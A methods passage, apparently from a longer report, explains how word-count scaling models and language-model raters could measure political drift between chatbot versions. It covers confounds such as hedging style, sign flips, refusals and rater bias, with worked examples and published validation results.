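Here θ(i) is the position of document i, which the researcher wants to know. The term α(i) allows for the document's length, and ψ(j) for how common word j is overall. The weight β(j) measures how much the use of the word changes with position, and in which direction. A word like "the" should have a large ψ and a β close to zero. If "border" has a β of 0.5, a text at +1 will use it about 2.7 times as often as a text of the same length at −1, since e^(0.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7. Benoit (2011), in *Day 9*, points out that words in this model have only a sensitivity to the author's position, whereas in Wordscores they have positions of their own.

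The researcher starts with only word counts and has to estimate both the texts' positions and the word weights. If either were known, the other could be found by ordinary regression. The usual method, which Riesch (2025) describes in *Wordkrill*, is for the software to start with rough guesses based on the word frequencies and alternate between the two regressions until the estimates barely change.

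The scale's unit and direction remain arbitrary. Doubling every position and halving every weight leaves the expected counts unchanged, so the software sets the positions to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Reversing the sign of every position and every weight also leaves the expected counts unchanged, because (−β) · (−θ) equals β · θ. The counts alone therefore do not determine the scale's polarity, meaning which end is left and which is right.

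Users of Wordfish usually set the direction of the scale by telling the software which of two documents should have the higher score, as quanteda's *Wordfish*, a software tutorial, does with Irish budget speeches. This is easy with manifestos, since hardly anyone doubts that a socialist party belongs to the left of a conservative one, but the order of two chatbot versions is what the researcher is trying to find out. A researcher who ran Wordfish afresh each month could find a swing from left to right that was only a change of sign, and Parschan found that mirrored runs are common. Including the same two party manifestos in every run would give the software texts to orient the scale by, but it would not make the scale political. Benoit warns that fixing the scores of two texts identifies the model without specifying the policy domain.

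### Tracing parties over time

Slapin and Proksch applied Wordfish to the manifestos of the main German parties from 1990 to 2005. They estimated a separate position for each party at each election, without limiting how far a party could move between elections. They used the same word weights for every year, which puts all the manifestos on one scale but assumes that a word keeps its political meaning for fifteen years.

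To estimate positions on economic, societal and foreign policy as well as a general left–right score, Slapin and Proksch divided the manifestos by subject and scaled each part separately. The estimates were less certain because each part contained fewer words, and the confidence intervals for economic policy were on average 54 percent wider than those for the general scale. They report that their estimates reflected changes in the party system more accurately than earlier time series did, and that words with strong political connotations separated the parties best.

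Manifestos suit the method unusually well because they are long, they belong to a single genre, and parties write them to set out political positions. One chatbot's answers also belong to a single genre, but its versions may differ very little in politics and a great deal in style.

Pooling all the versions in one run, as Slapin and Proksch pooled elections, also complicates long-term monitoring. The positions always have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so adding a new version changes the scores of all the old ones. If the new version is very different, the earlier ones will bunch together, and drift between them that looked large before will look small.

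### When style becomes the scale

Nothing in the Wordfish equation refers to politics, so the method returns whichever dimension best accounts for differences in word use. *Measuring political positions from legislative speech* (Lauderdale and Herzog, 2016) ranks the causes of these differences, roughly from strongest to weakest, as language, style, topic and political position. Stronger causes tend to obscure weaker ones unless the researcher holds them constant.

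This example uses four hypothetical versions of a chatbot, released one after another. Hedging words include "perhaps" and "generally", and the partisan words here are typical of the right.

| Uses per 1,000 words | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Partisan words | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Wordfish works with logarithms, so it compares word counts by their ratios. The log ratio is 1.39 for the rise in hedging words from 5 to 20 and 0.22 for the rise in partisan words from 4 to 5. Under the Poisson model, ignoring the change in hedging words would worsen the fit about 87 times as much as ignoring the change in partisan words. Wordfish would therefore place versions 1 and 2 near −1 and versions 3 and 4 near +1, and give the partisan words a weight close to zero.

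If the researcher had set the direction so that version 4 counted as further right than version 1, version 3 would appear to move sharply to the right, even though the chatbot's use of right-wing words fell with that release. Versions 2 and 4, which did increase its use of those words, would show almost no movement.

Wordfish always fails a null test when run on only two model versions, because standardising two positions puts them at −1 and +1 however little the versions differ. The original Wordscores rescaling has the same problem.

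Even replacing a word with a synonym can create distance between texts. Riesch notes that the model treats "debts" and "liabilities" as no more alike than "debts" and "pizza". Burnham (2023), in *Semantic Scaling*, gives the example of a question in dialect, "What do y'all think about Biden?" The question expresses no opinion, but "y'all" is more common in the American South, where voters tend to be less favourable to Joe Biden. A method that scales all language together could wrongly treat the word as a sign of hostility to him.

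Real debates produce the same kind of error. Lauderdale and Herzog ran Wordfish on the Senate debate of 23 December 2009, just before a party-line vote on the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance reform. Wordfish correctly placed most Democrats and Republicans at opposite ends of the scale, but it placed two Democrats who supported the bill, Kent Conrad and Max Baucus, at the far right. Conrad had announced that he would not talk about health care and spoke about the federal debt limit instead, and "debt" and "deficit" were words typical of Republicans in that debate. Baucus was managing the bill on the Senate floor and repeated Republicans' vocabulary when he answered their objections.

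Baucus's case matters more for chatbots, because they often set out an opposing argument before replying to it. An update that made a chatbot set out opposing arguments more thoroughly could shift its score towards the side it was arguing against.

Sometimes the main dimension is political but not the one the researcher expected. In *Position Taking in European Parliament Speeches*, Proksch and Slapin (2010) used Wordfish to test whether the speeches reflected left–right ideology, attitudes to Europe or national politics. According to Benoit, the resulting positions seem to match the parties' views on European integration better than their left–right placement in national politics.

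One response is to estimate several dimensions at once and hope that style and politics end up on different ones. Riesch's Wordkrill does this by adding further β · θ terms to the equation. But it requires the dimensions to be uncorrelated, and Riesch acknowledges that this can distort the results when the real differences are correlated. They would be correlated if, for example, a company made its chatbot more cautious and more conservative in the same series of updates.

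Another option is to scale counts of policy categories instead of words. Däubler and Benoit did this with a variant of Wordfish, using manifestos in which human coders had already sorted the statements into categories. A word like "perhaps" has no category of its own, so the coding removes most of the style before the scaling begins. A change in topic mix would still affect the counts, and the coding takes far more work than running Wordfish on raw text.

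### Scaling within debates

Lauderdale and Herzog's own solution to the problem of topic is Wordshoal, which compares speakers only with others who took part in the same debate. They define a debate as the speeches given under one title on one day by at least five speakers. The first stage runs Wordfish separately on each debate. The second combines the results:

position of speaker i in debate j = a(j) + b(j) · θ(i) + error

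Here θ(i) is the speaker's general position, and b(j) measures how closely debate j follows the general pattern. A debate in which word choice was unrelated to the usual divisions gets a b(j) near zero and hardly affects the result. If the first stage reversed a debate's polarity, b(j) is negative, which corrects the direction. Words can also change their meaning from one debate to the next. "Debt" can separate the parties in a debate on health care but be useless in a debate on the budget, where everyone says it.

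Wordshoal scores can match membership of the governing coalition much more closely than Wordfish scores do. In the Irish parliament of 2007 to 2011, Wordfish scores based on each member's combined speeches had a correlation of 0.31 with coalition membership, while Wordshoal scores had a correlation of 0.94. In the previous parliament, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.89. Wordfish also placed one small party, the Progressive Democrats, at opposite ends of the scale in the two parliaments, though it was in government throughout.

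The Wordshoal scale still separated government from opposition rather than left from right. The two largest parties were both centrist, but they sat at or near opposite ends because one led the government and the other led the opposition. When the Green Party joined the coalition, its average score moved from close to the main opposition party to nearly the same as the main governing party. Anyone who read the scale as a measure of ideology would have reported a huge drift, when the clearest change was that the Greens now had to defend the government.

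Adapting Wordshoal to chatbots would mean treating each question as a debate and each version as a speaker. Every version can answer every question, whereas most members of a parliament miss most debates. Lauderdale and Herzog therefore have to assume that a member's absence is unrelated to the position the member would have taken, an assumption they call "obviously wrong, but nonetheless useful". The same assumption would be a problem for chatbots if one version refused to answer the most divisive questions.

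Style is the more serious obstacle. Lauderdale and Herzog expect errors like those for Conrad and Baucus to average out over hundreds of debates, provided the same people do not keep departing in the same way. But a chatbot version that hedges tends to hedge in answer after answer. Since the second stage extracts whatever is consistent across debates, it would extract hedging as the general dimension, and adding questions would only make the estimate of hedging more precise.

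It can be hard to tell whether a scale derived from speeches measures a speaker's position or manner of speaking. Lauderdale and Herzog compared 22 female senators with men from the same party and state. The women's speeches scored 1.29 within-party standard deviations further left, but there was no such difference in their votes. The women may have expressed more left-wing views in debate than their votes revealed. Or the scale may have mixed left-wing speech with features of women's speech, since more of the women were Democrats. Lauderdale and Herzog tested the second explanation by adding another dimension to the scale, and the gap remained on the dimension that separated the parties. This is evidence against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a feature of speech that goes with party in every debate would also stay on the party dimension.

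Wordshoal estimates uncertainty more realistically than Wordfish. Like Wordscores, Wordfish treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, so its confidence intervals are implausibly narrow. Wordshoal's intervals depend on how many debates a member spoke in and how consistent the member's positions were. For a chatbot, the uncertainty would then depend on the number of questions rather than the number of words.

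### Building topics into the model

Wordshoal needs a label showing which speeches belong together. The text-based ideal point model, which *Text-Based Ideal Points* introduced, finds the topics itself and estimates positions at the same time. The expected number of times that word v appears in document d by author a is

λ(d, v) = Σ t(d, k) · n(k, v) · exp[x(a) · η(k, v)]

where the sum runs over the topics k. The first factor, t(d, k), is the amount of topic k in the document. The second, n(k, v), is how often a neutral author would use the word when discussing that topic. The last factor adjusts for politics: x(a) is the author's position, and η(k, v) shows which way the word leans within the topic.

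In Senate speeches from 2015 and 2016, the model found a gun control topic in which "gun" and "firearms" were neutral words. "Gun violence" and "background checks" became more common towards one end of the scale, and "constitutional rights" towards the other. If "background checks" had an η of −0.5, a senator at −1 would use the phrase 1.65 times as often as a neutral senator who talks about guns just as much, and a senator at +1 would use it 0.61 times as often.

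If a chatbot receives more questions about guns, t(d, k) should rise but the chatbot's position should not change. This is an advantage over Wordfish, which resembles a version of the model with a single topic. But the researcher has to choose the number of topics, and how well the model separates topic from position depends on the topics it finds. If one topic covers both hunting and school shootings, a shift from the first to the second can still look like a shift in position.

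The meaning of the scale also depends on whose texts are in the data. The model separated Republican senators from Democratic ones without using party labels. Applied to tweets by the Democratic candidates for president in 2020, it produced a scale from progressive to moderate. For versions of a single chatbot, x would be whatever changes word choice most consistently within topics. If version 3 writes "some experts argue" on every subject, the phrase can get a large η in every topic, which would make hedging part of x.

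The model also gives each author one position for all topics. Vávra, Prostmaier and colleagues (2024), in *A Structural Text-Based Scaling Model for Analyzing Political Discourse*, call this assumption very restrictive. Grok's updates in July 2025 would have violated it because they moved its answers to the right on some subjects and to the left on others. A single position could have shown almost no change because these shifts could have cancelled each other out.

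Their structural model replaces x(a) with x(a, k), a separate position for each author on each topic. It also relates these positions to author characteristics such as party, gender, region and religion. In the same Senate speeches, immigration and gun violence divided the parties most. On abortion, the speaker's gender made a significant difference, with women focusing more on women's health.

As the abortion result illustrates, these models will give two senators different positions if they hold the same view on abortion but only one of them talks about health. A researcher also cannot remove hedging from a version's score by adding it as another characteristic of the author. These characteristics help predict positions, so a tendency to hedge would help explain the version's score but would still be part of it.

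The structural model still assumes that an author's position is constant within a topic. A chatbot could become more favourable to visas for engineers and less favourable to asylum, and a single immigration topic would combine the two. Splitting topics more finely reduces this problem but leaves less text for each estimate. It also creates more scales whose polarity must be set. Because the model multiplies each topic's positions by that topic's own word weights, the signs can be reversed separately in each topic. Vávra and colleagues say researchers must fix the meaning of a positive position before the analysis.

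A model that accounts for change over time seems the natural choice for measuring drift. *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches Using a Time Varying Text Based* (Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün, 2022) extends text-based ideal points so that both the senators' positions and the wording of each topic can change from year to year. It applies this model to Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017 and finds that partisanship had increased in recent years.

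Letting the wording of topics change makes sense over 36 years, in which whole debates came and went, but it creates an ambiguity. If every author starts using a phrase at once, one cannot tell from the data alone whether the language changed or everyone's position did. This is less of a problem in the Senate, where about a hundred people speak in each period and many stay for decades, so a senator who moves stands out against colleagues who do not. A study of one chatbot has a single author in each period and nothing to compare it with. Adding other companies' chatbots would help only if they did not all change in the same way.

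Party embeddings, which Ludovic Rheault and Christopher Cochrane proposed in 2020, replace word counts with vectors. A neural network learns to predict words from their neighbours and a label for the speaker's party, which produces a vector for each word and each party. The main direction in which the party vectors differ serves as the scale. The labels group the speeches by party without specifying which side each party is on.

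Vectors handle synonyms better than word counts do, but Burnham notes that the method is designed only for legislators and separates the parties less well than votes do. A researcher could replace the party labels with model version labels, but the main direction among the version vectors would be as susceptible to differences in style as the Wordfish dimension is.

### Guessing the party from one phrase

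In their study of congressional speech, Gentzkow and colleagues asked how easily an observer could tell which party a speaker belonged to, rather than trying to place speakers on a scale.

The observer starts with no idea of the speaker's party, hears one two-word phrase, and knows how often each party uses every phrase. Let q_R(j) be the share of Republican speech that is phrase j, and q_D(j) the Democratic share. After hearing phrase j, the observer should believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability

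ρ(j) = q_R(j) / [q_R(j) + q_D(j)]

Partisanship is the probability that the observer can expect to assign to the speaker's true party:

π = ½ Σ q_R(j) · ρ(j) + ½ Σ q_D(j) · [1 − ρ(j)]

The invented reference texts from the Wordscores example can serve as the two parties. "Inequality", "border" and "policy" made up 40, 10 and 50 percent of the left text and 10, 40 and 50 percent of the right one. The probabilities that a speaker who uses each word is from the right are therefore 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. For the right, π is 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.59, and by symmetry it is the same for the left. π would be 0.5 if the parties used every word at the same rate and 1 if they shared no words.

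The obvious way to estimate π is to put the observed frequencies into the formula. This gives answers that are too high, because many phrases are rare and fall mostly to one party by chance. A small calculation shows how bad it can get. Take two equally large samples from the same unchanged chatbot, and suppose that each phrase occurs n times in the two samples together. The true value of π is 0.5, but the estimate will average about

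0.5 + 1 / (2n)

The formula counts chance differences in phrase use as real differences between the samples. If each phrase occurs only once, the estimate is 1, as if the samples came from authors with no vocabulary in common. With two occurrences it is 0.75, and with ten it is 0.55.

Congressional speech contains many rare phrases. Gentzkow and colleagues counted 508,352 different phrases after discarding the rarest, and found that the bias in a naive estimate of partisanship could be many orders of magnitude larger than the true signal. The bias also varied with the amount of speech in each session, which created a false trend. The naive estimate showed Congress as no more partisan in recent years than in the past. Excluding 99 percent of the phrases did not fix the problem.

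They corrected it in two ways. The simpler one, the leave-out estimator, scores each speaker's phrases using only what everyone else said, so a phrase that one Republican happened to repeat often no longer counts as evidence that this speaker is a Republican. Their preferred method fits a model of phrase choice with a penalty on differences between the parties, so a phrase counts as partisan only when the evidence is strong. It also adjusts for the speaker's state, chamber and gender, among other things.

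To test the corrections, they assigned party labels to speakers at random and reran the analysis. With random labels, the true value is 0.5 in every session. The naive estimate was far above 0.5, while both corrected estimates stayed close to it. A researcher comparing chatbot versions can run the same test by shuffling the version labels among the answers.

The corrected estimates for Congress are very different from the uncorrected ones. An observer who heard a one-minute speech (about 33 phrases after cleaning) would have assigned the speaker's true party a probability of 0.54 in the 1870s, 0.57 around 1990, and 0.73 by 2007–2009.

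Speakers can reveal their party through the topics they choose as well as the words they use, so Gentzkow and colleagues split the measure into two parts, using 22 topics they defined by hand. For the between-topic part, the observer learns only the speaker's topic, such as taxes or the environment. For the within-topic part, the observer hears a phrase from one topic's vocabulary, such as "tax relief" or "tax breaks". The overall within-topic figure averages across topics, weighted by how often each comes up. Most of the recent rise in the measure came from the within-topic part, which rose most steeply for immigration, crime and religion.

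### Telling two versions apart

If an old and a new version of a chatbot replaced the parties, π would measure how easily an observer could tell which version wrote a phrase. Giving both versions the same questions would remove much of the difference in topic, and using the within-topic figure would remove more. A high score could help detect that something had changed, but it would still not show that the change was ideological.

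In the hedging example, suppose an observer has a 1,000-word sample from either version 1 or version 4 and knows both versions' average word rates. The observer could identify the right version about 99 percent of the time by counting only hedging words, where the averages are 5 and 20. Counting only partisan words, where the averages are 4 and 5, would identify it about 59 percent of the time, not much better than chance. The versions can therefore be told apart almost perfectly, but nearly all of the difference comes from hedging, which has no political content.

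In Congress, the labels are political parties, so there is some reason to call a phrase that separates them partisan, though it may not be. Leaving out the adjustments for state, gender and the rest raised the estimate, presumably because some of the phrases that separate the parties also separate regions or men and women. "Version 1" and "version 4" only name two stages of a product, so a phrase that separates them need not be political. If one version always hedges more than the other, a comparison of the two can't adjust for hedging in the same way.

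Distinguishability also does not measure ideological distance between groups that really are political. Gentzkow and colleagues compared their results with the gap between the parties in congressional votes. That gap was about as wide in the late nineteenth century as it is now, though a minute of speech then gave almost no clue to the speaker's party. The voting gap began its current rise around 1950, some forty years before the rise in partisan speech. Gentzkow and colleagues conclude that speech and votes do not both express a single ideological dimension, and they suspect that the parties simply became better at crafting and coordinating their language in the 1990s.

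The measure can still help explain a change that a researcher has already found. Gentzkow and colleagues rank phrases by how far removing each one from the vocabulary would shift the observer's expected belief that a speaker is a Republican. The direction of the shift shows which party the phrase is associated with. Applied to two chatbot versions, the same ranking would show which phrases most distinguish them. Phrases such as "important to note" and "happy to help" at the top of the list would indicate a change of style, while "illegal aliens" and "undocumented immigrants" would suggest a change in slant, which the researcher could test with the anchored weights of the congressional scales. A researcher can determine whether the chatbot now favours different policies only by reading its answers as statements, not by counting phrases.

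## Language models as raters of political position

An LLM rater is a large language model that a researcher uses to score the position of a text. The researcher gives the model the text and a question, and the model returns a number, a choice between two texts, or a yes or no. Unlike a table of single-word counts, an LLM rater can distinguish "more immigrants, not fewer" from "fewer immigrants, not more". But the rater may have its own political leanings, which can distort a measurement of drift.

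### Asking and averaging

The simplest approach is to ask for the position outright. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, gave models tweets by members of the US Congress and asked, "Where does this text stand on the 'left' to 'right' wing scale?" The models had to answer with a number from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or with "NA" if a tweet had no political content. For longer texts, they asked a similar question about each sentence and averaged the answers:

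position = Σ s(i) / n

Here s(i) is the score of sentence i, and n is the number of sentences that received a score. Sentences marked "NA" drop out.

They compared the results with paid online participants' ratings of 899 tweets, the voting records of 98 senators, experts' coding of 18 British manifestos, and crowd workers' coding of 36 European Parliament speeches in ten languages. The best models' results correlated at above 0.90 with ratings by experts and crowd workers and with votes.

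Part of that success comes from telling Democrats from Republicans, which is fairly easy. On the tweets, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings overall, but 0.68 among Democrats' tweets and 0.66 among Republicans'. Two versions of a chatbot are probably closer politically than the two parties are, so the lower figures are the better guide for measuring drift. A classifier trained on about a million congressional tweets did worse within each party, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.56. GPT-4o also predicted one person's rating as well as the average of seven other people's did.

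The "NA" option can distort comparisons of mean scores, and models differ in how often they use it. GPT-4o gave a number to 557 of the 899 tweets, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one to 840. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions, and a rater places five answers at 30 and five at 60, for a mean of 45. After an update, the chatbot declines the five questions on which it used to score 30. The rater marks the refusals "NA", and the mean rises to 60, which looks like a large move to the right even though the chatbot has not changed its stance on any question it still answers. Comparing only the questions that both versions answered avoids this error, and the change in refusals can be reported separately.

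Le Mens and Gallego also asked how typical each tweet was of each party and subtracted one answer from the other. This worked about as well and gave every tweet a score. However, the score measures slant, since a text can be typical of a party without taking a position.

### Several raters and a defined issue

A general left–right question leaves the rater to decide what "left" means. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) instead defines six issues and describes all seven points on each issue's scale. On immigration, for example, 1 means few restrictions and easy paths to citizenship, and 7 means very low immigration and strict border controls.

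GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro applied these scales to 235 party manifestos in 21 languages. Each model wrote an English summary of a manifesto's content on an issue, then scored all three models' summaries, which gave nine scores. A second round of scoring, with three scored examples in the prompt, gave nine more. The final estimate is the mean of the 18 scores, excluding any "NA".

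The table shows correlations between these estimates and surveys of experts on each country's parties. The first column of figures shows how well two halves of an expert panel agreed, which is a realistic upper limit on how well the estimates could match the experts. The last column compares the original estimates with a rerun three months later, using updated versions of the same models.

| Issue | Experts with experts | Raters with experts | Original run with rerun |
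|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Social lifestyle | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Immigration | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| European Union | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Environment | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Decentralisation | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

The raters did about as well as one could hope on the first four issues. The low figure for decentralisation is probably due more to the manifestos than to the raters. Nearly all the parties favour some decentralisation in their manifestos, but experts, who also know how parties behave, place them across the whole scale.

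Small changes to the scoring prompt's wording had little effect on the scores. In a trial with nine wordings, 157 of 2,592 scores differed from the majority score, nearly always by one point. But one point is a sixth of the scale's range, so a researcher measuring drift should use the same prompt for every model version.

More seriously, when summarizing a manifesto that did not mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the party's general outlook, while Claude and Gemini were more likely to report only that the issue was missing. A rater that infers positions this way could assign a chatbot a stance on abortion from its tone, even if the chatbot refused to discuss the subject.

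### Comparing two texts at a time

It is often easier to say which of two texts is further right than to give each a number. *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts* (Wu, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) used pairwise comparisons to measure hostility to each US party in 500 tweets.

They first had GPT-3.5 answer a fixed series of questions about each tweet: what it says, which party it is mainly about, and whether it expresses dislike or blame towards that party. This is concept-guided prompting, and it plays the role of the codebook that researchers give to human coders. GPT-3.5 then received two tweets with their answers and had to choose the more hostile one or declare a tie. A statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, turned 10,000 of these choices into scores:

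P(i beats j) = exp[λ(i)] / (exp[λ(i)] + exp[λ(j)])

Here λ(i) is the score of text i. If one text scores one unit higher than another, it should win 73 percent of their comparisons.

Three people had also labelled each tweet as hostile or not. For hostility to Republicans, the rank correlation between a tweet's score and the number of people who labelled it hostile was 0.64. It was 0.55 when GPT-3.5 compared the tweets without the guided questions, and 0.03 for Wordfish. The corresponding correlations for hostility to Democrats were 0.61, 0.56 and 0.04.

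Pairwise comparison is well suited to measuring drift because a researcher can pair a chatbot's old and new answers to the same question and ask a language model which is further right. If the chatbot has not changed, the model should pick the new answer about half the time, which provides a simple null test. The researcher should present each pair in both orders, as Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) did in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, because a text's position in the prompt can affect the model's choice.

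The win rate does not measure the size of a shift, however. If every new answer is slightly further right and the rater notices each time, the new version wins every comparison, just as it would if the answers were much further right. Wu and colleagues also rescale their scores to run from 0 to 1. With only two versions, this would always put them at opposite ends of the scale, a fault Wordfish shares.

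### Asking what a text implies

Semantic scaling, the method that Burnham proposes, relies on textual entailment: would someone who read this text conclude that a given statement is true? The researcher writes statements such as "The author of this text supports Republicans", and a language model checks them against each text on the relevant subject. The result is a count of the liberal and conservative texts that each author wrote on each issue. A model borrowed from survey research converts the counts into positions:

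x(i, j) ~ Binomial(y(i), p(i, j))

log[p(i, j) / (1 − p(i, j))] = δ(j) + α(j) · θ(i)

Here x(i, j) is, for example, the number of conservative texts by author i on issue j, and y(i) is the total number of texts by that author. θ(i) is the author's position, δ(j) is how common such texts are, and α(j) is how strongly they separate left from right.

Semantic scaling estimates correlated at 0.95 with vote-based positions for 433 members of Congress, and at 0.90 with a measure based on Twitter connections for 10,000 Twitter users. Burnham then had an assistant read a sample of tweets from the 100 users on whom the two methods disagreed most. The assistant's labels correlated at 0.75 with semantic scaling and at 0.18 with the network measure.

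The standard version of the model would be a poor choice for chatbots because it treats the choice of subject as a sign of ideology. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are about guns and all 10 favour stricter laws. The liberal share on guns is 10 percent. If users later ask about guns twice as often, the share rises to 20 percent and the chatbot appears to move left. Burnham mentions an alternative that divides by the number of texts on the issue, y(i, j), instead of the total, which gives a share of 100 percent both times.

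### What reading adds to counting

With all these methods, the researcher chooses the dimension before seeing the results, and in Burnham's data that choice made a visible difference. The Squad, a group of very progressive House Democrats, looked fairly moderate on a scale that mixed policy with feelings about the parties, because its members often criticised their own leaders. Using separate scales for policy and party feeling removes that confusion.

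Clearly defining a scale's terms can make scores more consistent. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2023) asked GPT models to place Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders on a scale from authoritarian to libertarian. When they added an informal explanation of the two terms, the scores varied much less.

A rater that reads the text can also judge intensity and context. Benoit and colleagues contrast Karl Marx's description of capital as a vampire with a Liberal Democrat promise to review the living wage. Both are pro-worker, but any reader can see that Marx is much further left. A rater can also, in principle, recognise when a speaker is repeating an opponent's argument to answer it. Such repetition misled Wordfish in the Senate health care debate.

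Scoring sentences one by one loses some of this advantage. Suppose an answer begins "Opponents argue that immigration lowers wages" and continues "The evidence does not support this". Scored separately, the first sentence may be rated right-leaning, and the second may get no score because the model can't tell what "this" refers to. It therefore makes sense to score a chatbot's whole answer at once. Le Mens and Gallego got weaker results when they submitted entire manifestos in one prompt, but most chatbot answers are far shorter.

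### How models choose numbers

Language models use some scores more often than others. When Licht and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 9, the answers often clustered on a few values. Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. This clustering can hide a small drift if the old and new versions of the model being rated get the same common score, or exaggerate it if the new version shifts just enough to get the next one.

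One remedy uses the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible score:

weighted score = Σ s · P(s)

Suppose a rater gives the old answer a 60 percent chance of being a 4 and a 40 percent chance of being a 5, and gives the new answer chances of 90 and 10 percent. The most likely score is 4 both times, but the weighted score falls from 4.4 to 4.1.

Licht and colleagues tested the methods on fear of immigration, negative advertising and grandstanding in Congress. Pairwise comparison gave better measurements than asking for a number, but weighted scores were usually at least as good as pairwise comparison and needed far less computing. However, large models often assign so much probability to one number that weighting changes little, and companies that sell access to closed models reveal few or none of the probabilities.

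Drift is a distance between two scores, so measuring it requires small errors as well as a high correlation. In the same tests, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B ranked the advertisements almost equally well without examples in the prompt, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.89. But Llama's typical error was more than twice as large, at 0.29 against 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Does the rater lean, and does it know the author?

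There is good reason to suspect that language models used as raters have political leanings. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared models' answers to a German voting-advice questionnaire with those of the parties. It found a left-leaning bias in every model it tested, and a stronger one in larger models. A model with this bias could still place other people's texts accurately, since placing a policy on the political spectrum doesn't require supporting it. Benoit and colleagues found that the raters' scores had much the same distribution as the experts' on four of the six issues they studied.

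A language model may also score what it has learned about an author instead of the text. O'Hagan and Schein gave GPT-3.5 Turbo only the names of senators and got positions that closely matched those based on votes. Removing the names may not prevent this, because models can detect political identity from the writing. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to show that a language model's internal activity represents partisan identity.

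When Benoit and colleagues removed party names from their summaries, the new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the raters were scoring the text rather than recalling the parties' reputations, since more than half the summaries had contained no party name and the models that wrote them had seen the full manifestos. The raters' poor agreement with the experts on decentralisation is more convincing, because raters that relied on reputation should have matched the experts there too.

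### When the bias cancels

For measuring drift, the important question is whether the bias changes. The score of version v can be written as

score(v) = position(v) + bias(v) + noise

and, leaving out the noise, the difference between two versions is

score(2) − score(1) = [position(2) − position(1)] + [bias(2) − bias(1)]

A constant error cancels, as it does with fixed word weights. If the rater places everything 5 points too far left, the second bracket is zero. It is also zero if the rater recognises both versions as products of the same company and moves both scores by the same amount. But the bias can fail to cancel in at least three ways.

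The rater's bias may depend on writing style, which may also have changed. Suppose the rater places every text 5 points too far left, and hedged sentences another 10 points. If the share of hedged sentences rises from 10 to 50 percent, the average bias grows from 6 to 10 points left, and a chatbot whose stance hasn't changed appears to move 4 points left. Asking the rater to ignore style may help, but only a test on texts that differ in style but not stance can show whether it does.

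The rater may change between the two measurements. Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, had three models score the same sentences from European election manifestos for support for environmental protection, on a scale from 0 to 5. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the parties 0.48 points greener than experts did, and GPT-4o rated them 0.87 points greener. A researcher who used Claude one year and GPT-4o the next would find a shift of 0.39 points in documents that had not changed.

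The high correlations between Benoit and colleagues' two runs do not rule out a shift in the rater's scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Researchers can avoid this problem by having one fixed rater score the old and new answers together, without labels showing which model version wrote each answer. Open-weight models make this possible years later because researchers can download and keep them. Using them sacrifices little accuracy, as three of them produced scores that correlated with the experts' at 0.84 to 0.89 on taxes, social issues, immigration and the EU.

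Finally, the rater may be unable to detect the change. If it treats both a moderately left-wing answer and a centrist one as neutral, it will give both a 50 and miss a move from one to the other. In terms of the equation, the bias has changed by as much as the position, in the opposite direction. A rater with a milder form of this problem might compress the scale and report a move of 10 points as 6. Raters are also likely to miss new slogans and coded phrases, especially those that appeared after their training ended. O'Hagan and Schein found that GPT models could detect a far-right coded phrase in an invented example, but one success is little evidence that the models can detect phrases they have never seen.

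### Panels of raters

Averaging several raters' labels reduces errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), three models labelled the political direction of statements from an online questionnaire and disagreed on only 5 of 120 labels. Their agreement with human labellers was lower, at 0.73 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so the models must have shared some judgements that people did not.

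Disagreement among models is still a useful warning. Corti and Siraj found that their panel's scores tended to be further from the experts' on manifestos where the models disagreed more, although the rank correlations were only 0.36 for environmental protection and 0.43 for climate change. The models disagreed partly because they scored different shares of the sentences. GPT-4o treated about 4 percent as relevant, compared with 23 percent for Claude and 25 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

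Uneven coverage can also create false drift. The three models' average biases on environmental protection were 0.48 (Claude), 0.87 and 0.87, for a panel average of 0.74. If Claude scored a chatbot's old answers but returned "NA" for the new ones, the panel's bias would rise to 0.87, and the chatbot would seem to have become greener. A comparison should therefore use only answers that all three models scored for both versions of the chatbot, and should show each model's result as well as the average.

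## Tests on human-written text with known positions

Researchers have tested text scaling mostly on manifestos, speeches and news, because others have already judged where those texts stand. Nobody can observe a party's true position, so researchers use voting records or the judgments of experts, readers or hand coders as the standard and check how closely the scores match it.

### Agreement with experts and hand coders

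In *Computers, Coders, and Voters*, Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues (2015) ran Wordscores and Wordfish on 254 manifestos from 33 elections in Germany and Denmark. They compared the results with placements by experts and voters, and with those of the Comparative Manifesto Project, whose coders classify manifestos statement by statement. Wordscores approximately reproduced the project's positions. Kurrild-Klitgaard, one of the study's authors, writes on the page *Mapping policy spaces* (2015) that Wordfish needed longer texts and a more ideologically charged vocabulary to do as well. Chatbot answers are often short and even-handed, so they may meet neither condition.

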